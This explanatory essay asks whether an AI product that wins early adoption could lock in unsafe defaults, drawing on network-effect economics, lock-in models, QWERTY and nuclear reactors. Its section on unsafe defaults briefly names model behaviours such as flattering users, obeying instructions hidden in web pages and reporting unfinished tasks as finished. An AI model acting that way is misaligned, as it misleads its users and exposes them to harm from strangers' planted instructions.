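# Can an AI system that wins early adoption entrench unsafe defaults and shut out safer alternatives?

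## What does it mean for an AI product to become the standard with unsafe defaults?

A de facto standard is a product, format or protocol that most of a market uses and that others must work with, even though no official body chose it. Microsoft Windows became one for personal computers. In AI, the candidates include chat assistants, the interfaces through which other software calls a model, and agent platforms, which let a model act on a user's accounts, files and devices. All of them have defaults, which are the settings and behaviour that apply when nobody changes anything. A default is unsafe if it exposes users or third parties to avoidable harm, for example by letting an agent delete files without asking first. A product could win its market early for reasons unrelated to safety and spread an unsafe default to most people who use AI.

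This concern borrows from an older observation about pricing. Marketing texts recommend a low launch price for several kinds of market, including those in which standardisation matters. The usual reasoning is that a product with high penetration in such a market often becomes the industry standard, and its competitors end up on the margins "whatever their merits". Windows is the stock example. This rule of thumb combines two separate claims, that a low price increases market share and that market share then matters more than merit.

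### Buying share with a low price

The pricing half goes back to the economist Joel Dean, whose *Pricing policies for new products* (1950) contrasted two ways to launch a product. Skimming starts with a high price and lowers it later, so that the buyers who mind the price least pay first. Penetration pricing starts low, to reach a large part of the market quickly and get people talking. Later writers added that volume brings costs down. Farrell and Klemperer's survey *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006) centres on a further motive, which applies to products that people go on using. Customers who have settled in are worth more later, so firms compete hard for them at the start. Farrell and Klemperer call the resulting price path "bargain-then-ripoff".

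Penetration pricing is normally lawful, but from outside it can look the same as predatory pricing, which is illegal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly*, a report the department withdrew in 2009, sets out the test from the Supreme Court's 1993 *Brooke Group* decision. A plaintiff must prove that the prices were below an appropriate measure of the seller's costs, and that the seller had a dangerous probability of recouping the loss through higher prices later. Courts have not agreed on which costs count. One appeals court read the decision as referring only to incremental costs, the added cost of producing more output. On that reading, an AI company whose prices covered the computing behind each answer would probably not be liable, however much it had spent on training the model.

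The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, tells businesses that predatory pricing by large firms is rare and that courts are sceptical of such claims. In January 2025 it asked the public for evidence on whether predatory pricing is rare and whether firms have ways to recoup their losses other than raising prices. A new chair withdrew the request five days later, and *Statement Regarding Request for Public Comment* (Khan, 2025) republished the questions. A seller can therefore use low prices to move towards becoming the standard without breaking the law on pricing, and it can do so while its rivals remain in the market, provided its users stay.

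*Skimming or Penetration?* (Spann, Fischer and Tellis, 2015) examined how often firms price this way, using data on 663 digital cameras from 79 brands in one large European country between January 2000 and October 2003. A low price might only reflect a camera's basic features, so the researchers estimated the usual market price of each combination of features. The estimate used 22 attributes, such as resolution and zoom, and allowed for brand, season and the maker's past sales. They then sorted the cameras by how the launch price compared with that market price and how the gap changed afterwards. Three starting positions and three later movements gave nine possible paths, five of which appeared in the data.

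After adjusting for features, about 60% of the cameras launched at the market price. About 21% followed a penetration path, starting 18% below the market and falling further, and about 20% followed a skimming path, starting 16% above it. Without the adjustment, the penetration group grew to 32% of cameras and its launch discount appeared to be 67%, so much of the apparently aggressive pricing reflected plainer cameras. In *Most Firms Do Not Use Controversial Skimming or Penetration Strategies*, a notice from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, Tellis attributes the dominance of market pricing to conditions so restrictive that they leave firms little room for strategy.

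No group of cameras in the study started below the market price and then rose relative to it. We would expect that pattern if sellers had used low prices to gain captive customers. Cameras are a poor test of this, though, because the owner of a compact camera can pick any brand next time. The study shows that penetration pricing is a minority strategy even in a fiercely competitive new market, but it offers little evidence about products that people find hard to leave.

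### Share against merit

In *Does Quality Win?*, Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2009) tested the other half of the observation fairly directly. They collected data on 19 markets for personal computer products and services, mostly software, and scored quality from reviews in computer magazines. The market leader kept its place for 3.8 years on average. In 30 of the 34 cases where one brand overtook another in market share, the overtaking brand already led in quality or had recently taken the lead. For instance, Microsoft's Excel spreadsheet passed Lotus in 1993, four years after reviewers first rated it higher.

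Ratchford (2009), in *Quality May Not Win*, found the evidence impressive but incomplete. Products that firms never launched, because they thought the leader's user base unbeatable, are missing from the sample, and that tilts the result towards quality. And operating systems may be a counterexample: Windows and its predecessor DOS had dominated for more than 25 years without being demonstrably better than Macintosh or Linux. (Tellis and colleagues count the move from DOS to Windows as a change of leader, but Microsoft sold both.)

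Evidence that higher-quality products tend to win is weaker evidence that safer products do. Tellis and colleagues give attributes such as reliability, speed and ease of use as examples of quality, and a buyer notices those within a week. An unsafe default may do no visible harm for years, and the person it harms may not be the buyer.

### Why users stay

A de facto standard has force because it is widely used. An AI example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common way of connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. A formal standard is a specification that a recognised standards body has adopted or that the law requires, such as ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how organisations manage AI. *Open Source Standardization* (West and Dedrick, 2001) describes how sponsors of computer platforms have to give up some control to attract the makers of complementary products.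 A firm that sponsors a de facto standard faces the same trade-off, and if it gives up control to win adoption, it may later be unable to correct an unsafe default on its own.

A network effect is the gain to each user when more people use the same or a compatible product. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish direct effects, as among speakers of a language, from indirect effects, which work through the other side of a market. The clearer AI case is indirect, because every tool a developer builds for a protocol makes the applications that support that protocol more useful. A market has tipped when a lead starts to grow by itself because new users follow earlier ones.

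A switching cost is what a user loses or must spend to move to another product; someone who leaves an AI assistant may lose its memory of past conversations. Multi-homing means using several competing products at once, such as paying for both ChatGPT and Claude. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, used card transactions covering 174 million US consumers and found that multi-homing among paying AI users is common, though it has declined as the services have come to offer more of the same features. Only 20% to 45% of a provider's paying customers stay for a year, a smaller share than for many other subscriptions.

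Lock-in means that users stay with a product even though they would choose another if they were starting afresh. For example, a company is locked in if it no longer trusts its agent platform but keeps it because dozens of its procedures run on it. Staying with a product, or paying more for it, does not prove lock-in. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many model providers, closed models took roughly 80% of the traffic between May and September 2025. They cost on average $1.86 per million tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge), against $0.23 for open models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) attributes the premium to reliability, integration and the wish to avoid migration costs. But the paper also notes that switching models is comparatively easy on OpenRouter, so a good part of the premium probably reflects preference.

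Defaults, such as the assistant an employer installs on office computers, can steer people even without lock-in. Drawing on a survey of American consumers, Webster (2026) reports in *The AI You’re Given vs. the AI You Chose* that the ranking of assistants used at work changes completely when workers can choose.

### Where in an AI system a standard can form

"The standard AI product" is ambiguous because an AI service has several layers, which different people choose. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) models the market as three layers, in which providers develop models, platforms decide which of them to deploy, and users choose among platforms. A finer division helps with questions about defaults.

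| Layer | What people come to share | Who usually picks it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant app | The chat product that people open | The user, or the user's employer |
| Model API (application programming interface) | The service that runs a provider's model for other programs | Software developers |
| Request format | The structure of each message that a program sends to a model | Developers, often by following what existing tools accept |
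| Tool protocol | The rules by which an AI application finds and calls outside tools | Makers of applications and of tools |
| Agent platform | The software through which a model acts on accounts, files and devices | The user, or a company's IT department |
| Weight file format | The way a trained model's numbers sit on disk | Whoever publishes the model |

Dominance in one row does not necessarily carry over to the next. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reports that ChatGPT lost its majority among assistants in June 2026. It still had more than a billion monthly users that month. A request format can also outlast its inventor's lead. Many rival services accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced for its own models, so a developer can leave OpenAI and keep using the format.

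The layers of an AI product can also have opposite effects on switching. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that MCP makes switching easier at the protocol level, while the applications built around it keep model selection, authentication and the user interface partly specific to each provider. Stored memory and hosted databases of a customer's documents make leaving harder still, so switching can get harder even as model prices fall. A person who changes assistants for safety may also gain nothing if the weakness is in a protocol that both assistants use. Nor does more choice reliably help. In the model in *Market Games for Generative Models*, adding platforms or models does not necessarily leave users better off or make the market more diverse.

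### Three kinds of unsafe default

The most concrete unsafe defaults are technical security settings. One example is a server that accepts commands over the internet from anyone who can reach it, with no password. Another is a weight file format that lets a file run hidden code on the computer that opens it, as Python's pickle format does. A small change can usually correct such a setting, provided someone knows about it and nothing else depends on the old behaviour.

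An agent's starting permissions determine what it may do before its user has made any choices. They may let it read a whole mailbox, spend money or run commands without approval. The unsafe default is often the convenient one, because every request for approval interrupts the work that the user wanted to hand over, so a vendor that tightens permissions makes its product feel worse to new users.

Unsafe defaults in the model's own behaviour are harder to identify precisely. A model may flatter its user, follow instructions a stranger has hidden in a web page, or report a task as finished when it is not. These behaviours come from training, and users often cannot turn them off. A provider can change them for everyone at once by replacing the model, though the changes are not always the ones it intended. Unsafe behaviour and unsafe platform settings also make each other worse. For example, a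 model that obeys hidden instructions does far more damage on a platform that lets it send email unsupervised.

Most of the evidence so far concerns settings and permissions, partly because outsiders can check them. They can count open servers with a scan and read in a manual what an agent is allowed to do. Behavioural tendencies are harder to check because they show up only over many trials and may disappear or get worse in the next version.

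### The claim in four links

The claim that an early winner entrenches unsafe defaults is a chain:

1. Early share makes a product the standard.
2. The standard carries an unsafe default.
3. The default persists after the product has won.
4. Safer alternatives, meaning rivals that do the same job with less risk of a stated kind, cannot displace it.

All four links in the chain have to hold. If, for illustration, each had a probability of 0.7 given that the earlier ones held, the probability of the whole chain would be 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. Each step can therefore be plausible even though the whole chain is improbable. The probabilities have to be conditional because the links are not independent. For example, the installed base, meaning the users and equipment already committed to a product, helps to make it the standard and also contains everything that would break if the vendor changed a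 default.

Early adoption doesn't make a product the standard if users also use competing products or leave within the year, as many paying AI subscribers do. A widespread standard can also have no unsafe default of its own because it leaves the choice to each product that implements it, as MCP partly does with authentication. An unsafe default won't persist if the vendor changes it, which may take only one update for a hosted service. The harm then stops even if the product stays dominant. If only a rival is safe, the harm continues until users switch, and a default that disappears after two years has still exposed people for those two years.

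AI agents may be making it easier for users to switch products. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) divides switching costs into work that can be measured and automated, such as converting data and testing integrations, and coordination, where each user stays because the others do. AI agents greatly reduce the first kind and make it simpler to run two products side by side, but they do much less about coordination. A safer assistant that one person can adopt alone therefore has better prospects than a safer protocol, which is of little use until the makers of tools and applications also adopt it.

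## How can an early lead beat a better product?

In markets with strong network effects, a good start can matter more than quality. According to the Santa Fe Institute's profile of the economist *W. Brian Arthur*, Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that if several firms all enjoyed increasing returns, the market would go to whichever got a good start, but he could not say which firm that would be. Arthur took up the question in the 1980s by treating a market as a sequence of individual choices made in random order.

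Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) opens with an island where cars arrive at about the same time and no driver prefers the left or the right. Once enough drivers happen to keep to one side, the rest follow. Nobody could have predicted which side, and it need not be the better one. The paper turns this into a model, which became famous through a version published in 1989. Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In* reports over 13,000 citations for that version.

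### Two technologies and a wandering lead

In Arthur's model, technologies A and B compete to replace an outdated one. People arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out. Each has to choose at once, takes whichever technology has the higher payoff at that moment, and keeps it for good. R-types prefer A and S-types prefer B. The two types are equally common, and an observer cannot predict which will arrive next. The payoff from each technology rises with the number of people who have already chosen it. Neither technology has an owner who could cut its price.

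Suppose R-types value technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, S-types value them the other way round, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. At first everyone picks their favourite. A's lead, meaning its adopters minus B's, rises by one when an R-type arrives and falls by one when an S-type does. Once the lead exceeds 20, A's larger following outweighs the difference of 2, and S-types choose A too. From then on every newcomer chooses A, which widens its lead further. B wins in the same way if it gets 21 ahead. Arthur describes the market as locked in at that point, using the term for newcomers, who all make the same choice, as well as for people who already have the product.

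If A and B start level, each wins half the time. The lead takes an average of 21², or 441, adopters to reach one limit or the other, but the standard deviation is about 360, so it can take far fewer or far more. If it takes exactly 441, the winner has 231 adopters and the loser 210. The outcome is then settled, even though the shares are about 52% and 48% and would probably look even to someone checking the sales figures.

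If A's backers buy the first 10 adopters, perhaps by giving the product away, A is then 11 steps from winning and 31 from losing, and its chance of winning rises from 50% to 31/42, about 74%. (In Arthur's set-up, A has no backers.) Stronger network effects increase the effect of the same purchase. If each earlier adopter added 0.2, the market would settle at a lead of 11, after 121 adopters on average, and buying the first 10 adopters would give A a 95% chance of winning.

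These odds depend heavily on the even split in tastes. The next table keeps the original numbers and changes only the share of arrivals who naturally prefer A.

| Arrivals who prefer A | A's chance with no head start | With a lead of 10 | With a lead of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 74% | 93% |
| 45% | 1.5% | 11% | 55% |
| 40% | 0.02% | 1.2% | 30% |

If a modest majority of buyers prefers B, B nearly always overcomes a small head start for A, because the majority's preference outweighs that lead over a few hundred arrivals. Luck and launch discounts decide the outcome when tastes are close to evenly divided, or when the head start covers most of the distance to the limit. By the same arithmetic, a safer product that only 40% of buyers naturally prefer will almost certainly lose from a level start, even if its rival offers no launch discount.

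A safer product also benefits if its customers prefer it more strongly, even if they are no more numerous than the others. If S-types valued B at 12 instead of 10, A would need a lead of 41 to win them, while B would still need only 21 to win the R-types. That would exactly cancel A's bought lead of 10 and make the odds even again.

In the example, neither technology is better overall. But a better technology can also lose if it starts out less attractive and improves faster with use. Arthur shows this without any randomness by assuming that all buyers are alike. Suppose they all value A at 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, and B at 8 plus 0.2 for each earlier adopter. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so each buyer in turn correctly chooses A as the better option at the time. After 100 adopters, A is worth 20 to the next buyer, whereas B would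 have been worth 28 if the same people had chosen it.

### What a late entrant has to offer

A newcomer in the model chooses the smaller technology only if, leaving aside how many people have adopted each, it is worth more to them than the larger one by over 0.1 times the larger one's lead. If A leads by 100 adopters, that lead is worth 10 to each newcomer. S-types already favour B by 2, so B must improve by more than 8 to win them back. To win R-types, who favour A by 2, B must improve by more than 12.

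If the improvement falls between those two figures, B can compete again but isn't certain to win. S-types choose B again, R-types still choose A, and A's lead rises and falls between new limits. An improvement of 9 gives B a 26% chance of eventually taking the market. An improvement of 10 doubles B's initial value to S-types, yet gives it only an even chance. Against a lead of 1,000, the improvement has to exceed 98 before any newcomer chooses B. A new product with no adopters is worse off than B because it has to overcome A's whole following, rather than just A's lead over B.

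These calculations leave out harm to third parties. Suppose each adoption of A harms other people by 5, and B harms nobody. At a lead of 21, an S-type who chooses A gains 0.1 and imposes a loss of 5 on others. Because adopters don't count that loss, B has to win them on price, convenience or features alone. They count harm to themselves only as far as they know about it and take it seriously.

The law could make A's adopters pay the 5. If A's lead is below 30, every newcomer would then choose B. Between 30 and 70, R-types would still choose A and the outcome would be open. Above 70, all newcomers would choose A despite the charge. A charge that would have decided the outcome early would therefore change no one's choice at this stage, although the people harmed could at least receive compensation.

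Arthur similarly concludes that a small subsidy to a technology that has fallen behind does not revive it, while a large one can drive out the leader. If a government clearly favours one outcome, Arthur recommends steering the process towards it at the outset. But the government then has to judge technologies before anyone knows how good they will become. This is less of a problem for AI defaults than for choosing between whole technologies, because a regulator can object to a server that has no password without knowing which server will be best in ten years.

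### Users who wait for one another

Arthur's adopters consider only how many people have already chosen each technology. Real buyers also consider what others will do next, which is the focus of a 1985 paper by Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner. Suppose two companies share an old system worth 10 to each of them. A new system would be worth 12 to each if both switched, but a company alone on either system would get only 5.

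If each company knows the other's payoffs, neither gets stuck. The first to choose will move, because it knows the second would then rather follow and get 12 than stay behind and get 5. In theory the argument extends to any number of users choosing in turn, but the first of several hundred would have to trust every later user to reason the same way, which would be rash.

Uncertainty can keep even two companies from switching. The first may suspect that the second has its own reasons to keep the old system. The first can expect to gain from switching only if it thinks the second is more than 5/7, or about 71%, likely to follow. If each thinks the other is 65% likely to follow, both stay with the old system, even when they would be better off switching together. Economists call this excess inertia. The cause here is missing information, which a credible public commitment by a large user could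 provide.

Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, found that inertia can arise for another reason when the move to a new technology has to be gradual. Existing users of the old technology cannot switch, so the new network has to grow from people who arrive later. The first of them may be reluctant to adopt the new technology because they would spend time on a small network and bear more than their share of the burden of incompatibility, while later arrivals would get the benefit. But the move also strands the people on the old network, which stops growing, and newcomers do not take that loss into account. This can produce the opposite error, excess momentum, in which newcomers adopt the new technology although users as a group lose from it.

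*Notes on "Installed Base and Compatibility"* (Lai, 2009) uses a version of the model in which benefits rise linearly with the number of users to show when each error occurs. In the next table, one user arrives per period, each user adds 0.1 per period to the benefit of everyone else on the same network, and future benefits are discounted at 10% per period. The "advantage" is how much better the new technology would be per period if neither technology had any other users.

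| Installed base when the new technology arrives | It can win if its advantage is at least | It is certain to win above | Users as a group gain above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

When the advantage falls between the values in the second and third columns, either outcome is possible, depending on what newcomers expect. With the small base and an advantage of 1.2, the move would benefit users as a group, but it may not happen. With the larger base, an advantage of 3.5 makes the move certain, although the people it strands lose more than everyone else gains. In this model, a large installed base increases the losses that change causes, so much of the resistance to change is justified. This complicates the usual intuition that a large base leads to too little change.

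The last column counts only users, however. If each user of the old technology also harms outsiders by 2 per period, then with the larger base, society as a whole gains from a move when the advantage exceeds 2 rather than 4. The harm to outsiders doesn't change users' own choices, so newcomers may keep joining the old network even when an advantage of 2.5 justifies the move. An economist who looks only at users could call a market too eager to change when it is too slow for society as a whole.

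Incumbents can also exploit their installed base. Farrell and Saloner found that a temporary price cut can keep an entrant out permanently. In the example, an entrant with an advantage of 3.5 is certain to win against a base of 20. But if the incumbent discounts until its base passes 45, nobody will want to be the first to leave, even if sure that all later users would follow. The incumbent can then raise its price. The discount needs to be worth at most 25 to the first of these customers, and it shrinks to nothing as the base grows. Lai points out that such prices need not fall below anyone's average cost. The tactic could therefore pass the US legal test for predatory pricing, which is based on prices below cost.

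An entrant can respond by announcing its product early. Some buyers then wait for it, which slows the growth of the old network and gives the new one more users at launch. This tactic costs the vendor of a safer AI product little, but buyers have to believe the announcement, and it works just as well for inferior products. Farrell and Saloner's model includes cases in which an announcement leads users to adopt a technology that leaves them worse off overall.

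Farrell and Saloner also consider existing users who can switch only occasionally, such as when a contract comes up for renewal. Suppose a company would lose 20 a year while it was alone on a new system and gain 2 a year once its partner joined. At a discount rate of 10%, going first is worthwhile only if the partner's next chance to switch is at most a year away on average. When going first is worse than being left behind for a while, each company may wait for the other to start. Farrell and Saloner call this the penguin effect, because penguins are said to wait for another penguin to test the water. Frequent chances to switch reduce the loss from going first, so a monthly subscription is less of an obstacle to a safer product than a three-year contract.

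### When somebody can pay for adoption

Nobody in Arthur's model can invest in winning, but AI companies do. In *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities*, Katz and Shapiro (1986) found that the technology that is better now is likely to dominate when no technology has a sponsor, someone who owns the rights to it and will therefore pay to promote it. If only one technology has a sponsor, that technology has an advantage and may win even if it is inferior. If both have sponsors, the one that will be better later has the advantage.

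An early lead can beat a better product because a technology's owner can spend future profits on winning early customers. In a simple example, two equally large generations of buyers choose between two technologies that work equally well but differ in cost. The established design costs 8 per buyer in both generations. The new design costs 10 per buyer in the first generation and 4 in the second. Buyers in the second generation will pay up to 8 extra to be on the network that the first generation chose.

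If nobody owns either design, both sell at cost. The first generation buys the established design because it costs 8 and the new one costs 10. The second generation could buy the new design for 4, but it would lose network benefits worth 8, so it also buys the established design. Supplying one buyer from each generation costs 16 with the established design and would have cost 14 with the new one.

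If both designs have owners, the winner of the first generation can charge the second generation its rival's cost plus 8. For the established design, that means a price of 12 and a profit of 4, so its owner can afford to sell to the first generation at 4. The new design wins because its owner could charge 16 later and make a profit of 12, enough to afford a first-generation price as low as −2, which means paying people to use the product.

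Now suppose that only the established design has an owner, and that its first-generation cost rises to 12, making it the more expensive design in both generations. Its owner still expects a profit of 4 from the second generation, so the owner can sell to the first generation at 8. The new design has no owner to fund a discount, so it sells at 10 and the worse technology wins.

The technology with the future advantage can also win when it costs more overall. In this example, if the new design cost 13 in the first generation and 4 in the second, it would still win, even though its total cost would be 17 against its rival's 16. This is because a cost difference in the second generation counts twice, adding to one owner's later profit and reducing the other's. The double counting happens only if the loser stays in the market to compete for the second generation.

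Katz and Shapiro's result implies that a well-funded company with a safer product can start with the worse offer and still win, provided it can cover its early losses and its product will earn more from later customers. If the product's main advantage is that it protects third parties from harm, later customers will not pay more for it, and the company will have no extra profit to spend on a launch discount. The result therefore favors a safer product only where safety raises profits. Safety might do so by lowering liability or insurance costs, or by attracting customers such as banks that will not buy an agent platform without certain controls.

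Timing also limits the result, because in the example both owners compete for the first generation, before anyone has an installed base. A safer company that arrives later is competing for the second generation and has to offer 8 more than its rival to be on equal terms. With a safer open protocol, the problem may instead be that nobody expects enough revenue from it to pay for its early adoption. Its supporters could look for a large company that would benefit from the protocol's use without owning it.

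*New Network Goods* (Leão and Santos, 2003) studied two firms whose products appeal to different tastes. In one version of the model, most buyers favour one product in the first period and the other in the second. The firm that is popular first does better, whereas Katz and Shapiro, whose model leaves out differing tastes, found that the future technology has the advantage. Leão and Santos take their result as a reason why companies concentrate their advertising around a launch. AI assistants also appeal to different people, so a safer entrant would be unwise to rely on being the better product later.

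Money can also help by changing what buyers expect. According to a summary by Living Economics, an educational website, Katz and Shapiro later argued that a new company can commit a major asset to its system, or open the system to independent suppliers so that buyers need not fear high prices later. The website's example is the IBM PC, which displaced an established system partly because people expected anything with IBM's reputation behind it to succeed. A large AI company with a safer agent platform could benefit in the same way, but an unknown one would have to convince buyers that it will still exist in three years.

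### What keeps a market from tipping

A market tips toward one product most easily when people use only one product at a time, the products do not work together, tastes are similar, choices last for years, and everybody expects the leader to stay ahead. An early lead helps less if any of these conditions fails.

Multi-homing, or using competing products at the same time, removes much of the penalty for choosing the smaller one. In the numerical example, a person who could use both A and B would keep the benefit of A's larger user base, so B would only have to be worth more than the price and trouble of a second product, however large A's lead. This helps a safer product survive but does less to reduce harm, because someone who tries a careful agent while leaving a careless one connected to the same mailbox is still exposed to the careless one.

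Converters let users of one system work with another. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists converters and multi-homing together as one of four ways to make products compatible. In the other three, adopters choose separately, companies negotiate in a standards organisation, or everyone follows a leader. A new product that faces the 231 adopters A had at lock-in is competing with a following worth 23.1 to each new adopter. A perfect converter would give the new product all of that benefit, and one that delivered 80% of it would leave a gap of about 4.6. However, compatibility may remove the new product's safety advantage, because a secure protocol that accepts unauthenticated connections from older tools brings back the weakness it was meant to remove.

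Entrants do not always want compatibility, either. Katz and Shapiro (1992), in *Product Introduction with Network Externalities*, found that the firm with the new technology is biased against compatibility. If that holds for AI, the company behind a safer product might turn down the converter that would spread its default fastest.

Several products can last when buyers' tastes differ. In Leão and Santos's main model, the leader extends its lead only if network effects are strong relative to the differences between the products. The leader also charges more in the second period, which drives some buyers away. Its lead grows if the strongest personal preference for one product is worth less than twice the benefit of having a whole period's buyers on the same network, and shrinks if it is worth more. For example, a leader with 60% of first-period buyers gets about 57% of the next buyers if that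 preference is worth three times the benefit, but about 62% if it is worth 1.8 times.

In AI, the value of a lead also depends on how long it lasts. Adopters in Arthur's model never leave, but most of an AI provider's paying customers leave within a year. If 30% of each product's users stayed and nobody else joined, A's lead of 100 would shrink to 30 after a year and be worth 3 to a newcomer instead of 10. Network benefits may also level off, since the thousandth tool built for a protocol probably adds less than the tenth. Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market once the gains from further adoption run out.

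Fast improvement gives entrants more chances to offer the large private advantage they need. Katz and Shapiro's 1992 paper describes conditions in which markets rush into new, incompatible technologies instead of staying with old ones. In *Beyond Private or Public*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) suggest that rapid technical progress prevents stable dominance in language models, though they also warn of lock-in. Progress helps a safer entrant only if that entrant is making it. If new abilities bring a new market leader every year, the market could still move from one unsafe default to the next.

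Users' expectations can help either the early leader or an entrant. Spulber (2008) objects that theories of lock-in assume users cannot coordinate, and cites the European Commission's badly wrong prediction that Microsoft's Media Player would dominate its market. This objection is strongest where a few large buyers, such as governments or big employers, can agree on a change and announce it, and weaker where millions of people choose separately. An entrant's success may then depend on expectations it cannot control. In the Farrell–Saloner example, with an installed base of 20, a new technology with an advantage of 2 wins if newcomers expect it to win and loses if they do not.

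## Have safer or better technologies lost to earlier ones before?

Arthur's model shows that a worse technology can win by getting ahead early, but not how often this happens. Economists have argued over that question since the 1980s, mainly through historical cases, most often that of the typewriter keyboard.

### The QWERTY keyboard

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David traced the standard keyboard layout to a typewriter that Remington began making in 1873. Its inventor had rearranged the keys to stop the metal bars that carried the letters from jamming. QWERTY's early lead was small, with at most about 5,000 machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Newer typewriters without those bars did not need the layout, and some had a keyboard whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. The makers of these newer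 machines still began to offer QWERTY as an option between 1895 and 1905.

David attributed the success of Remington's layout to touch typing, which instructors taught on that layout from the start. Offices bought machines that the available typists could use, and trainees learned the layout that offices had. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn, so other manufacturers adopted Remington's layout. In the 1930s August Dvorak patented a rival layout. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which faster typing on Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days, and he concluded that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system".

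Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) replied in *The Fable of the Keys* that there was virtually no evidence of QWERTY's inferiority. In *Typing Errors* (1996), a version of the argument for the magazine *Reason*, they described tracking down the Navy report, which nobody citing it seemed to have read. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards, and their average speed rose 75%, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists had further training on QWERTY and gained 28%.

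But the Navy measured the two groups differently. For the Dvorak typists, it compared the first test with the last. For the QWERTY typists, it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which raised the starting speed and lowered the final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the higher starting speed alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was the Navy's leading expert on time and motion, and by one account he ran the trial.

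They preferred a 1956 trial for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of four-hour sessions on the Dvorak keyboard to regain their old speeds. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. The trial is good evidence about whether an employer should retrain its staff, but weaker evidence about which layout would have suited a beginner in 1890, because everyone in it already knew QWERTY.

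The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, thinks both sides of the QWERTY debate left gaps in their arguments. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that typewriter makers competed hard and could have trained typists on other layouts, but not that they did so in the years that mattered. David's claim that QWERTY had a much better rival has failed, though the rival may still have a smaller advantage. Puffert cites the ergonomics expert Donald Norman, who puts QWERTY about 10% behind the alternatives, while the studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite find an advantage for Dvorak of 2% to 6% at most.

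These figures matter for whether anyone is really locked in. If relearning takes 100 hours, a 10% gain recovers that time after about 1,000 more hours of typing, which is under a year for a full-time typist and nearly three years for someone who types an hour a day. A 2% gain would take 5,000 hours. Puffert accepts that switching would not be worth it. That seems right for most people but, on Norman's estimate, doubtful for professional typists.

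QWERTY thus illustrates fairly well that an early lead can last, but it is weak evidence that a much better product can lose. In a 2009 laboratory experiment, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

### Which mistakes could anyone have avoided?

Liebowitz and Margolis later argued in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that a critic who claims a market failed must show a "remediable" mistake, in which people knew of a better option, could feasibly have reached it, and still did not. By their standard, a market has not failed when history shapes an outcome without doing harm, as when one of two equally good video formats happens to win. Nor has it failed when a choice turns out badly for reasons that nobody could have known when making it.

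Many unsafe defaults easily pass the first half of this test, since engineers knew that a server without a password was dangerous long before AI agents existed. The definition also counts benefits to society as a whole, so a default that harms outsiders can be a remediable mistake even if every user is content with it. The word "feasibly" is harder to satisfy, because Liebowitz and Margolis include the cost of getting everybody to move and say there was no mistake if that cost exceeds the benefit. On a strict reading, almost any bad standard that has lasted could fail to count as a mistake, because its survival suggests that change was too expensive.

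Railways in Britain hauled coal in small, badly maintained wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. According to research by Peter Scott that Puffert summarises, replacing them with large modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24%. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and the law made the railways either carry even antiquated ones at set rates or pay their owners heavy compensation. The savings also depended on replacing a large proportion of the wagons. The small wagons disappeared only after the state had nationalised both the railways and the mines.

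Change was too expensive for the railways acting alone, but much of the expense came from rules about ownership and compensation, which Parliament could alter. So whether a mistake can be fixed depends on who is trying to fix it.

### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for the worry about AI, because it combines an early lead, public subsidy, sales below cost and a dispute about safety. Most nuclear power stations now use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. In the 1950s, however, Britain and France were building gas-cooled reactors, and Canada was developing one that used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* notes that gas-cooled reactors at first seemed likely to dominate.

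Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the best-known study of the case, attributes the success of light-water reactors to several early advantages. The US Navy chose light water because it wanted a compact reactor for submarines, and the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955. The US government also wanted a civilian plant quickly, to demonstrate a peaceful use of nuclear energy during the Cold War. American engineers already had experience with the naval design, so they adapted it for the plant that opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. The government later helped European buyers with loans and enriched fuel.

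Low prices then drove much of light water's further spread. From 1963 General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen complete "turnkey" plants at fixed prices. The two companies lost heavily on these contracts, perhaps as much as $1 billion in total. But the prices helped to convince electricity companies that nuclear power could compete with coal, and within a few years they had ordered dozens more light-water plants under contracts that made the buyers pay for overruns. Engineers gained experience with each plant, which made light water the sensible choice for the next one. France gave up its own gas-cooled design for light water in 1969.

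This was large-scale penetration pricing, and it seems to have worked in setting a standard, though the first dozen sales lost money. Pricing was not the only cause, since the navy's choice had already given light water its lead. The rival designs also had government backing.

It is harder to say whether a better reactor lost. According to Puffert, Cowan claims there are sound scientific and engineering reasons to think the alternatives might have been superior if they had received as much development. Nobody can check this because they never received it.

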